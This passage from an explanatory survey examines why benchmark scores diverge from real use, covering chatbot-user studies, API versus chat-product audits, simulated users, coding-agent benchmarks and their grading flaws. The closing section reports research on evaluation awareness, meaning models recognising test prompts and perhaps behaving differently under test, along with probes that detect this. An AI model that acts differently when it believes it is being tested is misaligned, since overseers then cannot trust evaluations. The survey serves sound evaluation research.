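*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) ran a similar comparison using ordinary benchmark items rather than free-form, unfamiliar cases like Oxford's. It used 396 questions from five parts of MMLU, after items with errors were removed. Workers recruited online in the US answered some questions alone and others with the help of a chatbot that was not named to them, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Workers earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Including the pilots, the study produced 7,336 conversations.

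The researchers also gave each model every question 50 times, with the answer options, and let it reply in its own words. A second model then picked out the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the main study for people who went straight to the chatbot.

| | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
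| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

The two "person alone" columns come from different people who did the same task, so the differences between them roughly indicate how noisy the results are. In college maths, the columns differ by 12 points.

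In maths and physics, people using GPT-4o did much better than people alone but clearly worse than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did no worse than Llama alone, because they corrected some of its mistakes, which roughly made up for the mistakes they caused by asking badly. On the moral questions, people alone did better than Llama. They scored 79% alone and 72% with Llama, so using it may have lowered their scores, though the difference could be due to chance.

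Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by about 25 points when the models worked alone and by 9 when people used them. Among people who first answered each question themselves and then consulted the chatbot, the lead was 5 points. The benchmark ranked the models correctly, but the gap it showed was nearly three times as large as the first of these leads and about five times as large as the second. The size of the gap would matter to a company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 narrowed in the same way in the Oxford trial.

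Chang and colleagues found that the format of the test affected scores even more than having a person use the model did. Many leaderboards make a model answer MMLU with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through the problem. GPT-4o scored 74% on elementary maths and 49% on high school maths this way, compared with 99% and 85% when it could answer in free text. People using GPT-4o scored 92% and 70%, so the letter-only format underestimated how well people did with the model, at least in maths. Across all subjects and both models, letter-only scores differed from users' scores by 21 points on average, and free-text scores by 10.

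Averages by subject also hide a lot of disagreement about individual questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy on that question was about 0.45. If the two had differed only by sampling noise, the correlation would have been around 0.9.

### Why the conversations went differently

A benchmark represents a conversation in which the user types the question as written, the model answers, and the user accepts the answer. GPT-4o labeled only 34% of the conversations as following this pattern.

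The most informative cases are more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o in which the user got a question wrong that the model always got right on its own. In 36% of them the model gave the correct answer and the user ignored it, in 43% the model never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In 69%, the user's first proper message wasn't a close copy of the question. Often it was a related question that lacked something essential, such as one of the numbers in a maths problem.

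The experimenters caused part of this by disabling copy and paste, which forced participants to retype the question or put it in their own words. Chang and colleagues argue that people with a question of their own have it in their heads, with no text to paste. That's true of most questions about health or relationships, but a student stuck on a maths problem usually has it on a screen or can photograph it. For that student, the model's score without a user may be the better estimate.

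The conversations also helped sometimes. When users correctly answered questions that a model almost always got wrong alone, the model had given them the right answer in nearly half of the cases. Their way of asking had produced answers that the official wording rarely did. Among people who first answered without help, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

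ChatBench's result seems far more encouraging than that of the Oxford trial, where a chatbot gave people no advantage, but the two studies made different comparisons. ChatBench compared using a chatbot with having no help at all, while the Oxford control group could use the web. ChatBench's participants also had a complete question and a list of options that included the right answer, so they only had to recognise it. In the Oxford trial, participants had to decide for themselves which facts mattered and then write down a diagnosis.

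### The same items through the API and the chat product

A test can differ from use even when the wording of the question stays the same. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.4 points between the API and the chat product. They tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families between March and May 2026, on items from nine benchmarks, with five runs each.

The researchers put most of their work into making the website and API results comparable. A program typed each item into the website in a new conversation, in a browser with no stored history, and sent the same text through the API within seconds, so that the model couldn't be updated between the two. The researchers turned off memory, chat history and tools. Gemini's web search couldn't be turned off, so they added an instruction not to use it to every Gemini prompt, on both the website and the API. They stripped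 the website's formatting from the replies and graded both sets with the same software.

The table gives the average score of the seven systems, in percent. The last column is the rank correlation between the systems' order through the API and their order in the product.

| | What it tests | API | Chat product | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
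| MMLU | Exam questions | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Reliance on stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
| WinoGrande | Choosing the word that fits a sentence | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
| AITA | Flattery | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert facts | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |

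The largest gap is on AITA, which uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each post comes in two versions, one with the writer in the right and one with the writer in the wrong. A model loses the point if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this on 73% of pairs through the API and 44% in the product. Without AITA, the average gap over the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points, so a good part of the headline figure reflects flattery rather than knowledge or reasoning.

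The direction of the gap varies. GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in ChatGPT than through the API on HellaSwag, BBQ and AITA, but GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT on WinoGrande, where random guessing would give 50%.

The products were also less consistent than the API. Wang and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same item were both right or both wrong. This happened 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the products.

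The average rank correlation of 0.52 is less worrying than it looks for anyone who chooses a chatbot by its benchmark scores, because the low values come mostly from tests on which the systems were almost equal. Through the API, all seven scored between 97.9% and 99.1% on GSM8K. Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, tied for first place, and Claude Opus, the largest, came last. Running the API test again would probably change an order based on such small differences. On AA-Omniscience, scores ranged from 14% to 63%, and the order in the products was nearly the same as through the API. The comparisons with Chatbot Arena showed the same pattern.

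### Looking for the cause

One obvious possible explanation is the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the company adds to every conversation in its product. An API request has no system prompt unless the programmer writes one. Versions of these prompts circulate online for five of the seven systems, so Wang and colleagues added them to the API requests and ran the items again.

The prompts lowered the API's agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the products' figure, but they didn't close the gap between the API's scores and the products'. The paper reports an average gap size of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The scores it lists for individual pairs of system and benchmark give smaller averages, 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them.

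Adding the published prompts to API calls did not reproduce the products' scores, because the prompts changed the API scores by the wrong amounts and sometimes in the wrong direction. On HellaSwag, GPT 5.3 Instant got 88% through the API and 91% in ChatGPT, but only 63% through the API with the prompt. On AITA, the prompt lowered Gemini 3 Flash from 86% to 56%, while the product got 67%. It raised Claude Opus from 79% to 88%, while the product got 68%. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could explain more of the gap. Changing the randomness of the replies had no clear effect on accuracy in the four models tested, and changing how long the model reasons mattered in only one of eight tests.

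The main uncertainty is whether both sides of the comparison ran the same model. Companies don't disclose exactly which version answers a message on the website, so Wang and colleagues had to match model names as closely as they could. If a company served its subscribers a cheaper variant, the audit would have compared two different models, and the website itself might not have lowered the score. Subscribers get the lower-scoring answers either way, but a researcher who wants to correct for the difference needs to know the cause.

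The audit also doesn't test ordinary use. The ARC prompts put 25 worked examples before each science question, which people don't do when they ask ChatGPT something. Most people also leave web search on, which would presumably help with the expert facts in AA-Omniscience. The 3.4 points measure the effect of the channel with nearly everything else held constant. The gap could be larger, smaller or reversed for someone with a messy question, a long chat history and search turned on.

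### 800 people and their own accounts

Ho and Koyejo studied chat history with a different Wang in an earlier paper, *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, published in December 2025. ChatGPT can remember facts about a user and Gemini can draw on their searches, while benchmarks test models without information about the user. The researchers asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 set prompts and send back the replies. They put the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API.

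Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations. When asked for companies, the API models suggested Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In people's own accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. Replies in those accounts were more varied for all nine prompts, so the API is a poor guide to what any one person will be told. The variation doesn't mean the answers are worse, since good restaurant recommendations should depend on where the person lives.

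The other four prompts were benchmark items, two medical questions from MMLU and two from a set on ethics. On the MMLU items, the users' accounts gave a wider spread of answers than the API did, and one question drew all four options. To avoid questions with an obvious answer, the researchers had picked items on which the models' answers already varied. The study can therefore show that answers vary more in real use, but not how many points a typical benchmark score would gain or lose.

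Personalisation can't account for all of the variation that the 800 users saw. The API audit found that products are less consistent than the API even in new accounts with memory turned off, so some of the variation would have occurred even if all 800 users had had new accounts with no history.

To get a full benchmark score, Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran 514 MMLU questions for ten simulated users. They either placed a past WildChat conversation before each question or gave the model a short profile of the person asking. Scores varied more between users than between repeated runs of the same test, and Gemini's scores were consistently lower than without a simulated user. The researchers compare the spread with the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a leaderboard and conclude that personalisation could completely reorder the ranking. The ranking would change only if personalisation affected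 the models differently, and the study tested only two models, neither near the top of that leaderboard.

### Simulated users

Studies with real participants are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model play the user. They give it a goal or a problem and let it talk to the chatbot they are testing. The results apply to real users only if the model behaves enough like them.

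Bean and colleagues repeated the Oxford trial this way, with GPT-4o playing the patient under instructions to use everyday language and claim no medical knowledge. After talking to the same three chatbots, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The models alone had managed 95%, so the simulation reproduced more than half of the fall, but its score was still far above that of real people. The simulated patient chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, against 56.3% for the models alone, so the simulation reproduced none of the fall on that measure.

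The simulation was worse at predicting which cases people would find difficult. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relation to real people's success on the same cases. Their choices of care were weakly related to real people's choices and varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. Real people reading the same case wrote different things and reached different conclusions.

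Chang and colleagues got better results after training their simulator. Before training, GPT-4o playing the user made too few human mistakes, and its results on individual questions correlated with real users' at only 0.41 when the chatbot was GPT-4o and 0.39 when it was Llama. For Llama, giving the chatbot the question directly, with no simulated user, was a better predictor, at 0.61. After the simulator was trained on conversations about 60% of the questions and tested on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. The improvement over using no simulated user is real for GPT-4o but slight for Llama. The test questions were also of the same kind as the training questions and asked by the same pool of workers, and a simulator trained on maths problems might be no use for medical complaints.

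*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users by how they behave rather than how well they score. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, had a model summarise what each user wanted, and gave that goal to 24 simulators. Another model then described the user's behavior in every real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests, reacted to replies and gave background. A program sorted these descriptions into 500 groups, and the researchers measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them.

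They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of users are distributed in the same way and increases the more their distributions differ. As a baseline, they compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals. The table shows some of the results.

| | Coding | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
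| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other on coding, and about twenty times as far on writing. UserLM-8b had the best result on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, so its training data may have included some of the same conversations. Larger models weren't reliably better; an 8-billion-parameter Llama came closer to real users than a 70-billion-parameter one. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 narrowed the gap slightly, to 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing.

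When simulating users on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at imitating people who reject a solution and ask for another, but it rarely produced the short, blunt orders that many real users type. It also greeted, thanked and praised the chatbot far more than real users do. A simple classifier given only the behavior descriptions, in numerical form, could tell real users from simulated ones at least 91% of the time for every simulator.

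Some of the gap may come from the chatbots, because the WildChat users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a newer model from the Qwen family. A better chatbot gives people less to complain about and fewer reasons to repeat themselves, so real users would probably have behaved differently with the newer model too. The baseline doesn't account for this, because both groups of real users had the older chatbots. Mehri and colleagues could separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the simulators by running the simulators against an old model.

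A simulated user that is more polite than real users could still produce the right scores, because thanking the chatbot probably has little effect on its accuracy. Short, blunt messages matter more because they are the most likely to leave out necessary details, such as where the pain is or one of the numbers in a problem. A simulated user that supplies every detail will make the chatbot look better than it is.

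## Coding agents: issue reports and developers' requests

Coding agents also do better when a request contains every detail. The best-known coding-agent tests, the SWE-bench family, take their requests from real bug reports. People write these reports for strangers who have only the text to work from, and they tend to include much more than developers tell an assistant.

### How a bug report becomes a test item

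Many programmers share their code on GitHub in repositories (project folders with a full history of changes). Anyone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can post a report, called an issue. Someone may then propose a code change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept the 2,294 items where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It succeeds if the tests for the fix pass and the tests for existing features still pass. The best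 model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these items and released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the full text of one of them. The issue is about pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code. The writer explains that it ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that show what kind of value a variable holds. The issue includes a few lines of code that show the problem, a picture of the current diagram, the label the writer wants ("a : String"), and the version numbers of three pieces of software.

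A developer using an assistant might type only "pyreverse ignores type hints in the class diagrams, can you fix that". This invented message describes the same problem, but the agent has to decide what the diagram should look like.

### The same tasks with less information

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions. An earlier paper, *Saving SWE-Bench*, had also rewritten issues to resemble developers' messages. But according to Kim and colleagues, it changed several properties of the text at once, so nobody could tell which of them affected the results.

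GPT-5.4 classified the contents of 718 opening messages that developers had sent to coding agents, using categories such as the problem, the desired behavior and the steps to reproduce a bug. In 88% of the messages, the developer gave only the problem, sometimes with extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro were that sparse. About 87% of the messages were casual, while 94% of the issues were formal.

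The researchers then chose 381 issues that contained every category, removed information until they matched the developers' messages, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in a casual style. The code and the tests stayed the same, so any change in the score comes from how the request was written. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, and the change in percentage points for each kind of task.

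| | Full issue | Shortened | Change on bug fixes | Change on new features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

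Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average. To find the cause, the researchers removed one category at a time for four of the models. Casual wording alone had no consistent effect. For bug fixes, removing the software versions, the steps to reproduce the bug and the miscellaneous extras lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total, but then removing the desired behavior lowered them by another 8. For new features, removing the user's reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. Only 5% of real messages contained the desired behavior or the reason.

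The ranking changed very little, although Kim and colleagues emphasise the change. The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.89. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second and leads Qwen3.7 Plus by half a point on the short requests. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between those two models shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the scores in their table imply a shift of 1.5.

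The average loss probably overstates the loss across SWE-bench as a whole, because the researchers chose the issues with the most information to remove. The real messages are also longer than the pyreverse example suggests, averaging 1,427 characters, or well over 200 words, presumably because some developers paste in long error messages. The study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at working out what a developer wants.

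### What happens after the first message

The developers' messages came from a log described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026 the log held almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to record their work with coding agents. These programmers are early adopters working on public projects, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Claude Code.

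Fixing bugs and adding features, the two kinds of task in SWE-bench, were only part of what these programmers asked for. Their most common specific request, at 18% of prompts, was for help understanding code. Debugging and writing new code each made up about 12%. SWE-bench's mix of tasks therefore doesn't match what these programmers wanted, and its requests are also unusually complete.

Sessions average about 13 prompts, so developers can add details they left out at first. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Yet 87.5% of sessions received a success score of at least 50 out of 100 from a model judge. In real use, a wrong guess often leads to a correction from the developer, but in RealSWE it makes the agent fail the whole task.

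In *Sharp Tools*, a smaller study, Kumar, Bajpai and Gulwani (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues in projects they knew. The developers resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked through an issue in steps succeeded more often than those who asked for the whole solution at once, though the two groups may also have differed in skill or in how hard their issues were.

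### Failing the task and failing to ask

A request is underspecified if it leaves out something the agent needs to know to produce what the person wants. Sometimes the agent can find the answer in the code. If it can't, it has to guess or ask. Asking makes sense when

c < (1 − p)w

where c is the cost of interrupting the user, p is the chance of guessing right, and w is the cost of a wrong guess. An agent that is 90% sure which color a button should be can go ahead, but one that is 90% sure which database to delete should ask.

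Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how agents handle such gaps. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules about what the agent may do are ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to files and tools, for 20,160 runs in total. The table gives percentages of runs.

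| Request | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Rules missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence of the agents' abilities. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version without a goal includes the file's name and a list of things the agent must not do, but doesn't mention counting. A sensible assistant would ask what the user wanted, but nobody answered questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that stopped to ask would normally fail.

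The zero in the last row is even less informative. In a scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The version without rules drops that ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". It also removes the warning in the profile tool's description that the tool exposes private information. The scoring program still counted opening the profile as a violation, even though the agent was following its instructions.

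The more useful finding is that agents asked in only about 14% of runs on the incomplete versions. The rate depended heavily on the harness, which is the software around the model. It was 26.6% in a harness called NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much the agents' questions might have helped if users had answered them. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average on the complete request. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the rules were missing, because agents had little reason to ask about rules they had never seen. The estimate is generous because it assumes that any question, however trivial, would get the user to supply everything missing.

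Giving credit for asking questions can change which system looks better. Codex led NullClaw by 2.3 points in the observed results, but NullClaw led by 6.4 points in the estimate that included this credit. The credit didn't change the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best on complete requests but came fourth and fifth of five on incomplete ones, with or without the credit.

A coding agent's clarifying question helps only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore studies both which information matters and which questions users can answer, using 700 underspecified programming tasks. The user is simulated, so the study may overestimate what real users know.

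### Tasks from recorded terminal sessions

Benchmark makers can also start from what programmers do instead of what they ask for. For *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 80,870 recordings from a site where people share their sessions in a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. Language models inferred each person's goal, wrote an instruction, rebuilt the necessary software and created tests. After filtering, 1,530 tasks remained.

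The researchers compared TerminalWorld's tasks with 241 from Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark written by experts. Terminal-Bench had few tasks on managing containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run), automated systems for testing and releasing software, or setting up cloud servers. Of the 1,280 different commands in TerminalWorld's solutions, 91% never appear in Terminal-Bench's. Unfamiliar tools caused some of the agents' failures. One agent spent 56 steps trying to build a DjVu document by hand, although programs for making one were already installed.

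Eight models solved between 49.0% and 62.5% of 200 manually checked tasks, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Chu and colleagues conclude that Terminal-Bench is a weak guide to real terminal work. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The Terminal-Bench scores were also the official ones, which developers may have obtained with different agent software.

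TerminalWorld's requests are also less realistic than the topics they cover. A model wrote the instructions, which must state exactly where to save the result and in what format. Most of the recordings were planned demonstrations, so they may leave out a lot of routine work and troubleshooting.

### Whether the grading is realistic

Even a request copied word for word from a developer can come with unrealistic grading. In the pyreverse item, the accepted fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests try to load a function with that name, which the issue doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name will fail.

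OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, including tests that require one particular implementation (35.5%) and tests for features not mentioned in the issue (18.8%). That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. The top score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

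Contamination made this worse. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some issues or their fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning named a parameter, memorized from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the issue didn't mention. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro for the time being. It also wants more privately written tests, like its own GDPval. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

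Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of several leading agents fell by between 11 and 17 points. One agent rose from eighth place to second, a larger change in rank than any in RealSWE's comparison of long and short requests.

The company Cognition built FrontierCode to make both the requests and the grading more realistic. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and decided what they would merge. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. Each task has blockers, which are requirements a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and lesser criteria such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the points. A language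 model can adapt the tests to the agent's code, so that a good solution doesn't fail because a function has a different name than the tests expect.

In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but the warning would be split if someone later changed where the function sends its text, so the solution failed a blocker. A maintainer might well object, but would probably ask for a one-minute correction instead of discarding the work.

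Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes fixing a second copy of a bug when the request mentions only the first. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at launch, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. Opus led Grok by 17 points, up from 7 on the previous version. Because Cognition changed the tasks, their size and the grading at the same time, the scores don't show how much of the wider gap comes from incomplete requests.

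Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, kept the tasks in the first version of FrontierCode private to prevent contamination, but this also makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Artificial Analysis has now run 132 FrontierCode 2.0 tasks itself for its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

### Skill and guesswork

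One argument for detailed requests is that vague ones test both programming skill and the ability to guess what someone meant. Cognition partly agrees, praising Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks spell out what to build, for "isolating pure model intelligence". One of those tasks is to write a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions state which features to leave out, what the hidden tests compare and how large the speed-up must be, so an agent's failure can't be attributed to unclear instructions.

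Guesswork can also make differences in skill look smaller. Suppose a request has two equally reasonable readings and the tests accept only one. A perfect programmer who picks a reading at random will score 50%. One who solves 70% of tasks under either reading will score 35%, so a 30-point difference in skill produces a 15-point difference in scores. Something like this may have happened in RealSWE, where every model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 19.8 points to 15.8. The full issues were still nearly as good as the short ones for ranking those seven models.

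SWE-bench Verified excludes vague issues because it's unfair to fail an agent for choosing a reasonable interpretation that the tests don't cover. Excluding them also made the requests less like developers' messages. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) created vague versions of the remaining issues instead of using naturally vague ones, because the natural ones have no complete version to compare them with.

But inferring what someone wants is partly a skill. A good programmer who hears about one bug will look for the same mistake elsewhere, and will follow the project's conventions without being told. A benchmark can fairly test this skill when the missing information is in the code or the agent can ask for it. AM-Bench's line-counting request doesn't meet that standard because it states no goal, while FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria are meant to cover only what an agent can infer. The shortened RealSWE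 issues probably leave out some details that an agent could get in these ways and some that it couldn't. Having experienced developers attempt the issues would show how many of the missing details a person can fill in.

A benchmark can use both kinds of test by running each task in both forms, as Kim and colleagues did. The score on the full version measures how well an agent does the work once it knows what to do, and the difference between the two scores measures how much it depends on being told. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, lost 10.2 points on bug fixes but only 0.5 on new features, so a developer using it has more reason to describe the desired result when reporting a bug than when requesting a feature.

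## Can models tell a test question from a user's message?

A request that leaves nothing out may come from a benchmark. Four lettered options, or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py, are stronger signs. If a model reacts to such signs, it may behave differently in a test than with a user, even when the test has the right mix of questions. In the first section's arithmetic, this reaction is part of the asking effect.

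Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". Most experiments measure less than the name suggests, because a program can sort messages by appearance without any concept of a test.

### Asking the model

The simplest experiment is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

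Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Some of the real transcripts came from WildBench and ShareChat. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, and the model's rating was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. One question in their pool is whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like, which is close to Ceraolo and colleagues' distinction between testers and inquirers. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

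Models' answers depend on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the likely motive behind items from SWE-bench and GDPval, it chose "to measure the model's performance" at most 5% of the time. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it answered that they came from a test more than 89% of the time. For SWE-bench, both answers are reasonable, since the person who reported the bug did want it fixed.

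The style of the replies also affects the ratings. All six models in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in ratings. These scores therefore measure more than how recognizable the user's message is.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Asking a model whether a prompt is a test may suggest the idea, and the answer may not be honest. Probes avoid both problems. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A researcher records these lists for prompts already labeled as tests or real use, then fits a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the two groups. The researcher can then label a new prompt by calculating its sum.

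*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes trained this way on Llama-3.3-70B also worked on real-world prompts, and infers that the model represents the difference between testing and use. But a probe can pick up any difference between the two groups of prompts it was trained on. If one group is mostly multiple-choice questions and the other is mostly chat, the probe may just be detecting multiple-choice questions.

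Devbunova (2026) tested that possibility in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* by varying a prompt's purpose and its format separately, which required four sets of prompts. One set contained benchmark items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and another contained the first messages of ShareGPT conversations. A third set, of test prompts in a conversational style, used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

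Devbunova had to create the fourth set, user requests that look like benchmark items. The language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they required and rewrote the suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or word problems. Its instructions for the MMLU-style questions were to keep the user's intent, supply exactly four options and avoid any mention of a test. Some rewrites included an answer, which Devbunova removed.

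Length could also have distinguished the benchmark items from the ShareGPT messages, because the items had a median length of 248 characters and the messages 113. Devbunova divided the items into 30 bands by length and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts in each set.

The standard probe was trained only on the benchmark items and the original ShareGPT messages, as in earlier research. The paired probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe labeled as tests, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations.

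| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K items | Test | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual opening lines | Test | Conversational | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT messages | Real use | Conversational | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT messages, rewritten | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's labels matched the format of the prompts almost perfectly, regardless of their purpose. When DeepSeek rewrote the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe labeled almost none of them as tests, so formal language wasn't the cause.

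Devbunova's conclusion that the paired probe did learn to recognize purpose is much less certain. The probe's final test used held-out prompts from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognize MuTual's dialogue and DeepSeek's rewriting. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains no problem to solve, so it is hard to see what would mark it as a test. The paired probe also labeled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, as real use. A probe that recognized purpose should have labeled some of them as tests.

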